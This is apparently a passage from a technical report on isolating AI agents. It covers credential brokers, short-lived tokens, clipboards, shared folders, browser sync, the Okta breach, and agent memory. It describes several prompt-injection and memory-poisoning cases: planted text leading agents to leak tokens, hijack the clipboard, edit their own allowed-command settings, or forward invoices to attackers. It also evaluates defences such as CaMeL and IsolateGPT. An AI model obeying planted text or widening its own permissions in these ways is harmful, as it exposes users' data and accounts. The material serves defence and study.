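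A more thorough solution is to keep the credential out of the agent's environment altogether. A broker is a trusted component outside the compartment that uses the credential on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for the web version of Claude Code. If the agent wants to upload code to GitHub, the broker works like this:

1. The sandbox holds a limited credential that identifies it to the broker.
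2. The agent sends its upload to the broker with this credential.
3. The broker checks the credential and the contents of the request. For example, it makes sure the agent is changing only the branch, or version of the code, that the session is supposed to work on.
4. The broker adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub accepts the upload, and the real token never enters the sandbox.

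Anthropic also keeps signing keys outside this sandbox. Its Managed Agents service, which runs agents for other companies, originally kept credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an attacker could get the tokens just by planting text that led Claude to read its own environment, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic now keeps OAuth tokens for outside tools in a vault, and a proxy retrieves them when the agent calls a tool.

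A broker can add a token only to a request it can read, and most web traffic is encrypted. Anthropic gives developers two options. They can build a tool that makes the request from outside the sandbox, which may mean a separate tool for each service. Or they can have the broker decrypt the traffic, which works with many services but is harder to set up.

A broker prevents an attacker from copying the token and using it elsewhere, but a steered agent can still use the broker for anything the broker's rules allow. In the first section's example, the connector forwarded a calendar session's request to the bank because all the sessions shared one login. A broker with the same rules would also forward that request, even if it kept every password secret. To prevent this, the broker needs to check which session sent the request and what that session is for.

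The broker also becomes an attractive target. Drift and Context AI both held tokens for many users, and an attacker who broke in could take them in bulk. A company that runs a broker for thousands of agents has to protect it against the same kind of theft.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

If an attacker does get a token, it should open as little as possible for as short a time as possible. For an agent that schedules meetings, a well-designed token would work as follows:

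1. The user lets the agent read and edit one calendar, but not email or contacts.
2. The calendar service issues a token that works only there and expires after an hour.
3. It ties the token to a private key held by the agent's software or broker.
4. With each request, the software uses the key to prove that the token belongs to it. The service also checks the expiry time and whether the token permits the action.

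*OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), an internet standards guide, covers tying tokens to one sender and limiting them to one service as protections against misuse of stolen tokens. Okta supports DPoP, which ties a token to its sender by checking that the sender holds a private key. An attacker who stole only the token could not use it, but one who controlled the software that uses the key could make that software sign requests.

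An expiry time helps most against an attacker who acts slowly. An attacker entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and copied the data on August 17. A one-hour token from the first day would have expired by then, though a refresh token could have supplied a new one. But the copying took only about three minutes, so an attacker who started at once could have finished well before the token expired.

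Narrow permissions limit what even a quick attacker can do, but some services offer only broad permissions, and users may accept whatever an app requests. Anthropic also warns that a developer who gives an agent a limited token is assuming what the agent can't do with it. A more capable model may find a harmful use that the developer missed. This is a good reason to keep tokens out of the sandbox too, though the agent could still find a harmful request that the broker allows.

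### An account for the agent

A user can also give the agent its own account instead of sharing theirs. For example, a company could give a coding agent an account that can propose changes to one repository but not approve them. The company's records would then show which changes came from the agent, and the company could disable the account without locking out an employee.

Anthropic's Cowork uses a more limited version of this idea, giving each local virtual machine its own token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. The company has not settled whether agents should have their own identities across services or act as extensions of their users, but it expects the answer may be a mixture.

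Separate accounts can create new problems when several people share an agent, as in the first section's example of an employee who gets an agent to read out salaries. The service receives a request from an authorized account, so the agent has to keep track of who asked for the information and what that person may see. A company that creates an account for every agent could also accumulate many forgotten service accounts with no clear owner, which Okta notes attackers often use.

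### Passwords that the model can't see

Some sites offer neither delegated tokens nor separate accounts, so the agent has to log in as the user. A password manager can do this without giving the password to the model, as in the Chrome design that Parker describes.

The browser also has to keep the agent from reading a password after the password manager enters it, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some agents could read passwords displayed as dots. A safe design would hide the password field from the agent or keep the agent off the page until login is complete. The site then gives the browser a session cookie, so the agent can still use the account until the cookie expires or someone logs out.

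### Misuse while the session lasts

Suppose an email agent uses a broker, and its token permits only reading and sending mail and expires after one hour. Planted text can still get the agent to forward private messages or send fraudulent ones to the user's contacts. At one message every five seconds, the agent could send 720 before the token expired. Revoking the token early would stop further messages but wouldn't bring back the ones already sent.

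The attack may also be hard to notice. Anthropic points out that when planted text has steered an agent into leaking data, the log contains only a successful request that the agent had permission to make. A broker can limit the damage by allowing, say, five messages per session and asking the user before the agent writes to a new address. The attacker could still use those five messages to send private information to someone the user already knows, or to a mailing list that the attacker has joined.

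## Clipboards, shared folders and sync

People need to move text, files and settings between compartments, but the channels they use can carry more than they meant to move. Even if a broker keeps a password away from an agent, the user may have just copied that password to the clipboard, or saved it in a browser that syncs it to all their devices.

| Channel | Who starts a transfer | Who can read the data | How long it lasts | Does the user see the transfer? |
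|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipboard that a virtual machine shares automatically | The user, by copying anything | Programs on the host and in the guest | Until someone copies something else | Usually not |
| Qubes clipboard | The user, with separate key presses to send and receive | The qube the user picks | The shared copy lasts until the user pastes it | Yes |
| Writable shared folder | Any program on either side, once the user has set it up | Both sides | Until someone deletes the file | Usually not |
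| Qubes file copy | The user, who names the receiving qube | The receiving qube | Until someone deletes the copy | Yes |
| Browser sync | The browser, once the user has signed in | Every device signed in to the account | Until someone deletes it from the account | Rarely |

### Clipboards that virtual machines share

Desktop virtual machine software can usually link the guest's clipboard to the host's. According to Oracle's *Security Guide* for VirtualBox, the two-way setting lets the guest read and change the host's clipboard. Anyone who connects to the guest over the network gets the same access. Oracle also offers one-way settings and leaves sharing off by default in new machines.

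VMware turns off clipboard sharing on its server products because programs in a virtual machine can read the clipboard once the user switches to that machine's window. On Workstation Pro 17, its desktop product, VMware leaves sharing on by default, even between two virtual machines.

Suppose a user copies a bank password from a password manager, then clicks on the agent's virtual machine to check on a task. If the host and the virtual machine share a clipboard, a compromised virtual machine can now read the password, even though the user hasn't pasted anything.

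SPICE, which displays a virtual machine's screen on another computer, shared the clipboard even more freely. It did so without warning the user, according to Red Hat's bug report *CVE-2016-3066 spice-gtk*. Red Hat rated the impact as low and in 2018 had no plans to fix the problem. Ivan Kozik commented on the report that users might feel safe because they had never installed the helper program that SPICE needs in the virtual machine, but an attacker who took over the machine could install it. Kozik thought VMware Workstation had a better compromise, because a virtual machine there can read newly copied data only after the user switches to its window.

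Several suppliers now leave sharing off by default. Kicksecure's *VirtualBox Guest Additions* reports that Kicksecure, a security-focused version of Linux, had two-way sharing on by default in version 17 and off in version 18. Su (2025), in *Enhanced security defaults for Windows 365 Cloud PCs*, announced that Microsoft would also turn sharing off by default for new Cloud PCs, which are Windows machines that run on its servers. The change also covered shared drives, printers and some specialized USB devices, but not mice, keyboards or webcams. Microsoft wanted to reduce data theft and malware.

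Some customers then had trouble turning the clipboard back on. One wrote under the announcement that pasting had stopped working in mid-August and that Microsoft's recommended settings didn't restore it. Microsoft has since begun previewing controls that let administrators allow or block sharing depending on the user, the device and the network, according to its *What's new in Windows 365 Enterprise and Windows 365 Flex*.

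Clipboard sharing should usually be off by default for an agent's virtual machine. The user can type a request or attach a file, and the agent doesn't need to see everything else the user copies.

### The Qubes clipboard

Each qube has its own clipboard, and a global clipboard moves text between them. Qubes OS's *How to copy and paste text* describes four steps:

1. The user copies the text normally, which puts it on the source qube's own clipboard.
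2. The user presses a second key combination to copy it to the global clipboard. A notification gives the number of bytes.
3. The user selects a window in the target qube and presses another combination. Qubes moves the text to that qube's clipboard, wipes the global clipboard and shows another notification.
4. The user pastes normally.

A password copied from one qube to another doesn't reach any other qube, including the one that runs the network hardware. If all the qubes shared a clipboard, every one of them could read the password.

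A malicious qube can still open a new window just before the user presses the keys in step 3, and the text may go to that window instead. Changing a desktop setting may prevent this, but the Qubes developers haven't confirmed that it always does. The text also stays on the target qube's clipboard until the user copies something else there or restarts the qube, so the user might later paste a password into a search bar by mistake. An optional service wipes the clipboard after a minute.

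The Qubes OS developers advise copying only from more trusted qubes to less trusted ones, because pasted text could exploit a bug in the program that receives it. This advice is hard to follow with an agent, because a user who trusts the agent's qube less than their own still has to get the agent's answer back from it.

The design also relies on a person pressing the keys. An agent inside one qube can't send those keystrokes to the desktop, but an agent that controlled the desktop from dom0 could. An attacker could then use planted text to make that agent move data between any two qubes.

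### Leftover text in Bulletin 11

Requiring a separate action for each copy doesn't help if the software passes on more than the user selected. *Qubes Security Bulletin #11* (Rutkowska, 2014) describes such a flaw in Qubes, which kept the global clipboard in a file and sometimes wrote new text over the old without deleting the rest.

Suppose a user sent 40 characters from qube A to the global clipboard but never pasted them. The user then sent 10 characters from qube B and pasted into qube C. Qube C would get the 10 characters from B, followed by the last 30 from A, which the user had never chosen to give it.

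The leak could happen only under an unusual combination of conditions. Qube B had to run Windows, because copies from Linux qubes used different code that didn't have the flaw. The text from A had to be longer than the text from B, and the user had to copy A's text without pasting it, since every paste wiped the clipboard. Malicious software in a qube couldn't trigger the leak by itself. Qubes developer Marek Marczykowski-Górecki found the flaw and fixed it with an update to dom0.

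An attacker would have had to wait for the user to make the right sequence of copies. An automatically shared clipboard gives a compromised guest more than that attacker would have gained, even if the software has no flaws.

### Clipboards and browser agents

A web page can influence what an agent puts on the clipboard. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable*, described a demonstration posted on social media in which buttons on a page made the Atlas agent replace the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link, apparently without the agent detecting it. If the user later pasted the link, it could lead to a fake login page that stole passwords and one-time codes.

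In that case the harm would come after the agent had finished, when the user would have little reason to connect the link with the agent's visit. The evidence is a single demonstration, and Nolan reports no thefts by this method.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes two related cases among its 11 studies of attacks on agents. In one, a web page used the clipboard to get a command into a terminal, and the agent ran it. The attack adapted a trick that criminals already use on people. In the other, a steered model produced text containing control codes, which the terminal executed when it displayed the text. Such codes could change the clipboard, among other effects.

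Christodorescu and colleagues propose requiring the user's consent before an agent pastes from a browser into a terminal. They admit that this would make the agent less useful and would leave the user to judge which text is an instruction and which is data. They also suggest removing dangerous control codes before the terminal receives the text.

Giving the agent's virtual machine its own clipboard would prevent the attack on Atlas's user, because the malicious link would stay in the virtual machine. A command could still get from the agent's browser to the agent's terminal, since both are inside the virtual machine, but it would run there and not on the user's computer.

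### Why a writable folder works in both directions

A user who wants an agent to edit documents often shares a folder with its compartment. Suppose the folder holds a web shop's code and a password file the user has forgotten about. If text planted by an attacker steers the agent, the agent can read the passwords and send them out through any network connection it has.

The same folder can carry an attack back to the host. The agent can change a document, script or settings file that the user may later open on the host, where it opens or runs with the user's permissions. The attacker doesn't need to break out of the virtual machine, because the user's own program reads the hostile file from the folder. Windows Sandbox, a temporary virtual machine for running untrusted programs, has both risks. Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox configuration* warns that shared folders might let malicious software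 "affect the system or steal data."

Settings files deserve particular care because programs often apply them without asking the user. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw that let Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, edit its own settings. Planted text could get Amp to add commands to the list it was allowed to run automatically, or to connect to an attacker's server. Either change let the attacker run code on the developer's machine. The researchers recommend that agents be unable to change such files without a person's approval. A user who shares a project folder could follow this advice by making only the settings files read-only.

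The amount shared matters as well. SharedRoot exposed so much because Cowork had shared the Mac's file system with the guest, though the session needed only one folder. Other people may also get access through the guest. Oracle warns that anyone connected remotely to a VirtualBox guest can open the shared folders, and that the user can't turn sharing off for remote users alone.

### One-way copies

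Making a folder read-only for the guest stops hostile files from coming back through it, but the guest can still read everything there.

| Arrangement | Can a compromised session send out the user's files? | Can it send hostile files back? |
|---|---|---|
| Writable folder, with network access | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only folder, with network access | Yes | Not through the folder |
| Read-only folder, no network access | No, unless another channel is open | Not through the folder |
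| Empty folder for results only | Only what it got elsewhere | Yes |

Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox sample configuration files* include an example of the third arrangement. The user opens an unknown download in a sandbox that has no network connection and can read the downloads folder but not write to it. Windows lets the sandbox share folders by default, but administrators can forbid this or make every shared folder read-only.

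The third arrangement suits a person looking at one file better than it suits an agent, which has to return a result and often needs the network. A reasonable alternative is to give the agent read-only copies of the few files it needs and an empty folder for its results. This would keep the user's other documents out of reach, but a steered agent could still leak the copied files, and the user would still have to treat the results with suspicion.

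Qubes normally copies files instead of sharing folders. According to Qubes OS's *How to copy and move files*, the user selects a file in the source qube, then chooses the receiving qube in a dom0 dialog. The receiving qube gets a copy of that file but no access to the original folder, so a break-in there can't expose files the user later adds to the folder.

A copy meant to go one way may also carry data back. The 2026 flaw in copying files from dom0, for example, allowed an attack through the receiving qube's reply.

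### Opening files in disposable machines

A disposable machine helps when the user has to open a file from a stranger. The user sends the file to a new virtual machine, which opens it and is deleted afterwards. If the file takes over the program that displays it, the attacker gets a machine that contains little besides the file.

Sending a file to another machine for opening has also leaked data. *Qubes Security Bulletin #9* (Rutkowska, 2014) reported that when a qube did this, the space reserved for the file's name could carry up to 255 bytes of leftover data that the user had not approved sending. This leak is small compared with the risk of opening a hostile file next to one's own documents.

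A disposable machine protects an agent from hostile code in a file, but not from hostile text. If the machine opens an invoice and passes the text to an agent elsewhere, the agent receives any planted instructions along with the amount due. Passing on only a number would keep the instructions out, but this works only when the user knows in advance which facts the task needs.

The same caution applies to files that an agent downloads. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its *Browser control risks* recommends treating the agent's downloads as untrusted and keeping them in a separate folder.

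### The Okta breach

Users choose which clipboards and folders to connect, but browser sync copies data in the background, sometimes to devices that an employer has never seen. In 2023, browser sync probably helped an attacker get into the support system of the login company Okta.

In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's chief security officer gives the company's account of the breach (Bradbury, 2023). An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop. The personal account held the username and password of a service account, an account meant for software, which could view and update customers' support cases.

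From September 28 to October 17, an attacker used the service account to open files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of the total. Some were HAR files, recordings of browser traffic that customers send to help support staff investigate problems. These recordings can include session tokens that still work. The attacker used such tokens to take over the sessions of five customers, including Cloudflare.

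The password company 1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta at first suspected that malware or phishing had hit 1Password. The security company BeyondTrust made a similar report on October 2. Okta missed the attacker's downloads for 14 days because it was checking its records of files opened through support cases. The attacker had gone directly to a list of files, which created a different kind of record.

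On October 13, BeyondTrust gave Okta a network address that the attacker had used. Okta traced it to the service account three days later and disabled the account on October 17, which was 18 days after the first report. It also revoked the tokens in the stolen files. Over the next two days it found a gap in its logs, and then more stolen files whose tokens it had to revoke.

Okta did not establish every link between the laptop and the stolen files:

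| Step | How certain Okta was |
|---|---|
| The employee used a personal Google profile on the work laptop | Established |
| The personal Google account held the service account's password | Established |
| The attacker got the password by compromising that Google account or the employee's personal device | "Most likely" |
| The attacker used the service account to open files from 134 customers | Established |
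| The attacker used tokens from the files to take over five customers' sessions | Established |

Some later accounts, including BeyondTrust's, state as fact that the password came from the employee's compromised Google account, but Okta didn't determine whether it leaked through that account or a personal device. Okta later reported that an outside forensics firm, Stroz Friedberg, had found no further malicious activity and that Okta's conclusions had not changed. This supports Okta's account of the damage, but the explanation for the leaked password is still only likely.

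By late November, Okta had found that the attacker took more than it first announced, including the names and email addresses of nearly all users of its support system (Krebs on Security, 2023). Many of these users were Okta administrators, and about 6% of Okta's customers had administrators who logged in without multi-factor authentication. Phishing emails to these administrators could do a lot of harm.

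Okta responded by blocking personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops. This was a sensible fix even though one step of the attack was uncertain. It keeps Chrome from saving work passwords to a personal account, so it helps whether an attacker breaks into the account or the device. An employee could still type a work password into a personal device. Okta also began making its customers' administrators log in again when their network changed, which makes a stolen token less useful.

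### How sync spreads one device's problems

According to Google's *Get your bookmarks, passwords, and more on all your devices*, Chrome can save passwords, payment details, addresses, extensions and settings to the user's Google account. They are then available on every device where the user has signed in to Chrome with that account.

Suppose a user signs in on a clean work laptop and on an old home computer that has malicious software. Sync can cause trouble in two ways:

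- The user saves a password on the work laptop, and Chrome makes it available on the home computer. The malicious software there can steal it without ever touching the work laptop.
- The malicious software adds an extension or changes a setting on the home computer. If Chrome syncs the change, it reaches the work laptop, where the extension may be able to read the pages the user opens.

The Okta breach is evidence for the first of these, since a password most likely leaked after leaving a managed laptop. The second follows from how sync works, but the breach isn't an example of it. Users can choose what Chrome saves to the account, so they can sync bookmarks without also syncing passwords and extensions.

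### An agent's profile with the user's account

If the user signs in to the agent's separate Chrome profile with their usual Google account, sync can bring in their saved passwords, payment details and extensions. Google's list of synced data doesn't include cookies, so the agent may still be logged out of the bank. But a steered agent may be able to log in with the saved password, as it could in a Firefox container. Signing in to Chrome generally also logs the browser in to Google's own sites, including Gmail, where the agent could find password-reset links for other accounts.

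If a steered agent saves a false delivery address or installs an extension, sync may also copy the change from the agent's profile to the user's phone and laptop. Deleting the profile after each task can then be much less useful, because the changes would stay in the account and reach the next profile as soon as the user signed in.

OpenClaw recommends a dedicated browser profile for the agent, with sync and password managers turned off if possible. This is good advice for other agents too. OpenClaw's default profile is separate from the user's personal browser, but a built-in option attaches the agent to the user's real Chrome session. Its developers warn that an agent connected this way can act as the user on any site the profile can reach.

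A one-time import creates some of the same risk as continuous sync. Nolan reported that Atlas asked users to opt in to sharing their password keychains. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that people could easily import all their passwords and browsing history from Chrome without realizing what they were sharing. Turning sync off afterwards wouldn't remove the imported passwords, so the user would have to delete them from the agent's browser or change them on each site.

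## Context and memory carried between sessions

Even a flawless virtual machine with its own browser profile, no sync and no shared clipboard can't stop a hostile web page from influencing what an agent does with a private document. The agent's language model works from a single body of text, called its context, which contains instructions and private documents alongside web pages written by strangers.

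Many agents, including Cowork in the cloud, also save parts of the context for later sessions, so text from one session can reach another even after the first session's files and logins are gone.

### One context for every tool

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's context to a program's memory. Programs that run one after another exchange data only through explicit channels such as files, but an agent's tools all share one context. If the agent fetches a web page and then sends an email, the page's text is still in the context when the model writes the email.

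The researchers studied four open-source agents: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. None deliberately isolated one tool call from the next. They then tried 16 attacks, up to three times each. Some came from a person who was allowed to message the agent, and others from a malicious skill, an add-on that teaches the agent a new task. The table covers ten of these attacks and leaves out any that didn't apply to a particular agent.

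| Agent | Successful attacks between users, skills and memory | Successful attacks on the agent's code, settings and secrets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| IronClaw | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

NemoClaw's sandbox protected most of the agent's code, settings and secrets, but it didn't isolate users or skills from one another inside the sandbox. In all four agents, one user could read another user's session, which is most serious when a team shares an agent. Even when an agent has only one user, a malicious skill could tamper with its memory in three of the four agents. The tests used the recommended default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once, so they don't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

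Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each user a separate session store, which is ordinary engineering. They also suggest giving each tool call its own context with only the data it needs. This is harder, because an agent often has to combine the results of several tools to finish a task.

### How a note outlasts its session

Agents need memory because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The agents in that study keep text files of long-term lessons and daily notes. When a conversation gets too long, they replace it with a summary. This step, called compaction, can carry planted text into permanent memory.

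In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe memory as a cycle of writing and reading. If $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$ and $\tau_t$ is the record of that session, then

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1}).$$

Here $U$ is whatever the system does to save new notes, such as extracting facts or merging entries. When the user makes the next request, $x_{t+1}$, the search procedure $\rho$ selects the relevant notes, $c_{t+1}$, and the system adds them to the context. Neither step depends on which virtual machine or browser profile the session uses.

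In an example based on theirs, a supplier's email contains planted text that misrepresents the user's preferences about invoices:

1. The agent reads the email while looking up an order.
2. When the session ends, the memory system saves a note that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address.
3. The user deletes the virtual machine. A week later, the user starts a session in a new one and asks the agent to send an invoice.
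4. The memory system finds the note and adds it to the context, and the agent sends a copy of the invoice to the attacker.

With memory, the attacker may get every later invoice as well as the one they might have got without it. The email is no longer in the context, so the agent has little evidence that the note doesn't reflect what the user wants.

Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on 155 series of sessions that covered office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They planted hostile text once in each series and tracked what happened to it. All five were vulnerable, though to different degrees. When another model refined the planted text to suit each system, attack success rose by between about 2% and 31%.

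The researchers distinguish persistence, in which the agent keeps retrieving the original note, from propagation, in which the hostile text spreads to other notes. For example, if the agent obeys the note about invoices, the memory system may record that the agent sent a copy to the attacker's address. That record could remain in the agent's memory even after a user finds and deletes the original note.

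An agent that reads its memory more freely is easier to attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared OpenClaw with another agent, Hermes. Hermes loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves notes only when it searches for them. Hermes was much more vulnerable to every kind of attack tested on both agents.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on how its memory stores text. *MemPoison* (2026) measured corruption rates of 55 to 67% across ten agents without defenses. Memory that stored text whole was the most vulnerable. Summaries only partly weakened the hostile text, and memory that broke text into separate facts did better. Summarizing a session before saving it is therefore a poor substitute for controlling what a note can make the agent do.

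### Companies that ask to be remembered

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that outside content could lead ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to save false memories about a user and use them later. Businesses have tried something similar for marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to make AI assistants remember a company favorably, for instance as a trusted source. The companies usually put these prompts behind a button offering to summarize a page. Clicking it opened the assistant with the company's text already filled in as the user's request.

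Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many changed an assistant's memory. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviors that people had reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked. But the companies behind the attempts were legitimate businesses using freely available tools, so this kind of manipulation evidently takes little skill. It could still do harm if, for example, a user later asked which investment service to choose.

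Microsoft's protections include filters for known attacks, a separation between user instructions and outside content, and a page where users can view and delete memories. The separation may not help against these buttons, because they put a company's text where the user would normally type. The memory page helps only users who check it and recognize an entry they didn't ask for.

### Limiting what a remembered fact can do

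Filters detect text that resembles an attack, but a false memory can be an ordinary statement. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), false statements that made up 1.2% of an agent's memory cut its accuracy on a set of questions from 85% to 30%. Screening the content didn't help, because the statements contained no instructions to detect. Ranking memories by the reliability of their source made no measurable difference in one test. In another, it pushed out every memory the agent needed and cut accuracy to about 4%.

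*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a more successful approach, which restricts what the agent can do with a memory from an untrusted source. The system labels each piece of information with its source when saving it, and later rewriting can't remove the label. In the invoice example, the attacker's address would still be labeled as coming from an outside email, so the system would refuse to send anything there unless a separate step had approved the address.

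None of 1,152 attacks succeeded against this system, while 38.2% succeeded against an unprotected agent. Both agents completed the same number of ordinary tasks. In another test, the protected agent still resisted attacks after eight intervening sessions, while attacks on the unprotected agent still succeeded 51 to 61% of the time.

This is strong evidence for checking a memory's source before the agent acts on it. But the system protects actions such as sending data or making payments, so it probably wouldn't stop a false statement that only changes the agent's advice.

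### IsolateGPT: apps around a hub

Another way to limit the damage is to divide the context itself. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) give each third-party app its own process, language model and memory. The apps communicate only through a central hub. Suppose the user asks the system to email a colleague a report from a cloud drive:

1. The hub's planning model reads the request and picks the email app.
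2. The email app's model works out that it needs a file and asks the hub for help.
3. The hub tells the email app what format to use for the request. With the user's permission, it passes the request to the drive app.
4. The drive app returns the file through the hub, again with the user's permission.
5. The user approves the final email before the app sends it.

Ordinary software, not a language model, relays the messages, so it can't follow planted instructions to skip a check. The hub also warns the user if a request doesn't fit its original plan.

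The researchers tried 1,598 attacks. On a similar system without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, which always carried a warning. The attacks could succeed only if the user ignored the warning, so the protection depends partly on how carefully people read permission requests.

IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of the test queries, but 42 of the 103 queries used no apps at all. The cost was much higher when several apps were involved:

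| Type of query | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps sharing data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

These times don't include how long users would take to decide on permissions, because the tests granted permission automatically. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Newer models are faster and cheaper, but the extra planning for each app would still add time.

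IsolateGPT doesn't try to stop attacks inside a single app. A hostile email could still make the email app misuse the other messages there.

### CaMeL: a plan that outside text can't rewrite

CaMeL, which Trail of Bits suggested as a future defense for browser agents, separates planning from reading. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to use two models, one with tools and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose the user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to a colleague. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) and other follow-up work describe the design, it works like this:

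1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized and emails the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with its source and keeps it away from the planning model.
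5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks any rules about who may receive data from that source.

Planted text in the notes could make the summary false, but it couldn't add a second recipient, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the notes.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which a lead agent gives subtasks to others. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement:

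| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With CaMeL extended to the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The older models benefited most, but GPT-5.5 still appears to need the protection, since the Atlas browser leaked data in most of Wang and colleagues' runs with that model. The attacks in this benchmark were probably too weak to show the benefit for GPT-5.5.

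CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of professional tasks, applying it to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Extending it to the whole team lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Better models seem to write better plans without seeing the data, so this loss may keep shrinking.

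### Summaries that turn into instructions

The few attacks that got past CaMeL on individual agents all worked the same way. In one demonstration, the user asked a lead agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The lead agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The summary included text that had been planted in the database. The messaging agent treated everything from the lead agent as its user's instructions, so it followed the planted text and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

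Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. The invoice note caused a similar problem when the agent in a later session treated text from an email as the user's preference. Keeping the source label attached to the text helps in both cases.

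CaMeL is harder to use with an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the agent normally looks at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in a simpler benchmark without screens. The system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance if the researchers counted the best of five attempts, but only 28% with a single attempt.

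An attacker can also influence which branch of its plan the agent takes. If the plan includes closing cookie notices, an ad that imitates one can get the agent to click it and open the attacker's site. CaMeL allows the click because it was already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried to catch such tricks by checking the screen against the page's code and by asking a second model, but some attacks got past both checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that CaMeL's labels can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a branch.

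### AgentSandbox: less data for each task

Zhang and colleagues' AgentSandbox pairs a persistent agent with disposable ones. When the user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, a component called the data minimizer selects the parts of the user's profile that the disposable agent needs. It might supply the travel dates and food preferences but withhold the credit card number until the agent has to pay for something. If it is unclear whether the agent needs a piece of information, the system can ask the user.

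A separate firewall checks everything the disposable agent sends or receives. In the researchers' example, a compromised flight-search tool returns an instruction to authorize a $500 payment to an attacker. The firewall should block the payment, but even if it didn't, the agent would have trouble paying without the card number.

When the task ends, a response filter checks the result before it reaches the persistent agent. The design depends heavily on this filter because the persistent agent has the user's full profile and a lasting memory. Text planted in a paragraph of travel advice could reach the persistent agent and remain there after the disposable agent that collected it is gone.

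### Oversharing without an attacker

Giving an agent less data also helps when nobody is attacking it. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) studied how much irrelevant personal information agents reveal while shopping in *SPILLage*. In one example, a user with diabetes wants affordable glucose test strips, and the agent also knows that the user is divorced. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product category for divorced people.

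The researchers ran 180 tasks on Amazon and eBay with two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs. Agents overshared in every combination. In one set of Amazon runs, they directly revealed irrelevant details 905 times through clicks and other navigation, and 182 times through typed text. A filter that checked only what the agent typed would have missed most of these disclosures. A network allowlist wouldn't have stopped them, because the information went to the shop the user had chosen.

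Removing irrelevant details before the agent started raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. Most gains were smaller, and in one case success fell by 3.3 points. Still, the agents generally worked at least as well with less information, so this kind of protection may do little harm to performance.

Telling the agent to ignore irrelevant information was less successful. In a small test with 13 fictional users, it raised disclosures from about 59 to 86 per 100 actions, perhaps because it drew the model's attention to those details. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better, but withholding a detail ensures that the agent can't reveal it.

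Memory makes oversharing more likely because it brings facts from old tasks into new ones. Wu and colleagues had a user give a medical app details of a recent heart surgery and then book a flight. A system without isolation passed the medical details to the travel app, which had asked for personal information without saying what kind. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first. When they refused, the travel app received none of the saved information, so they had to retype even their name and email address.

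### Tasks that need mixed data

Some tasks require an agent to handle private data and untrusted text together. To book a flight, an agent has to enter the user's passport number on a page that the airline controls. To answer a stranger's question about an order, it needs the stranger's email and the customer's records. A data minimizer can remove the user's medical history from these tasks, but the remaining data is useful to an attacker.

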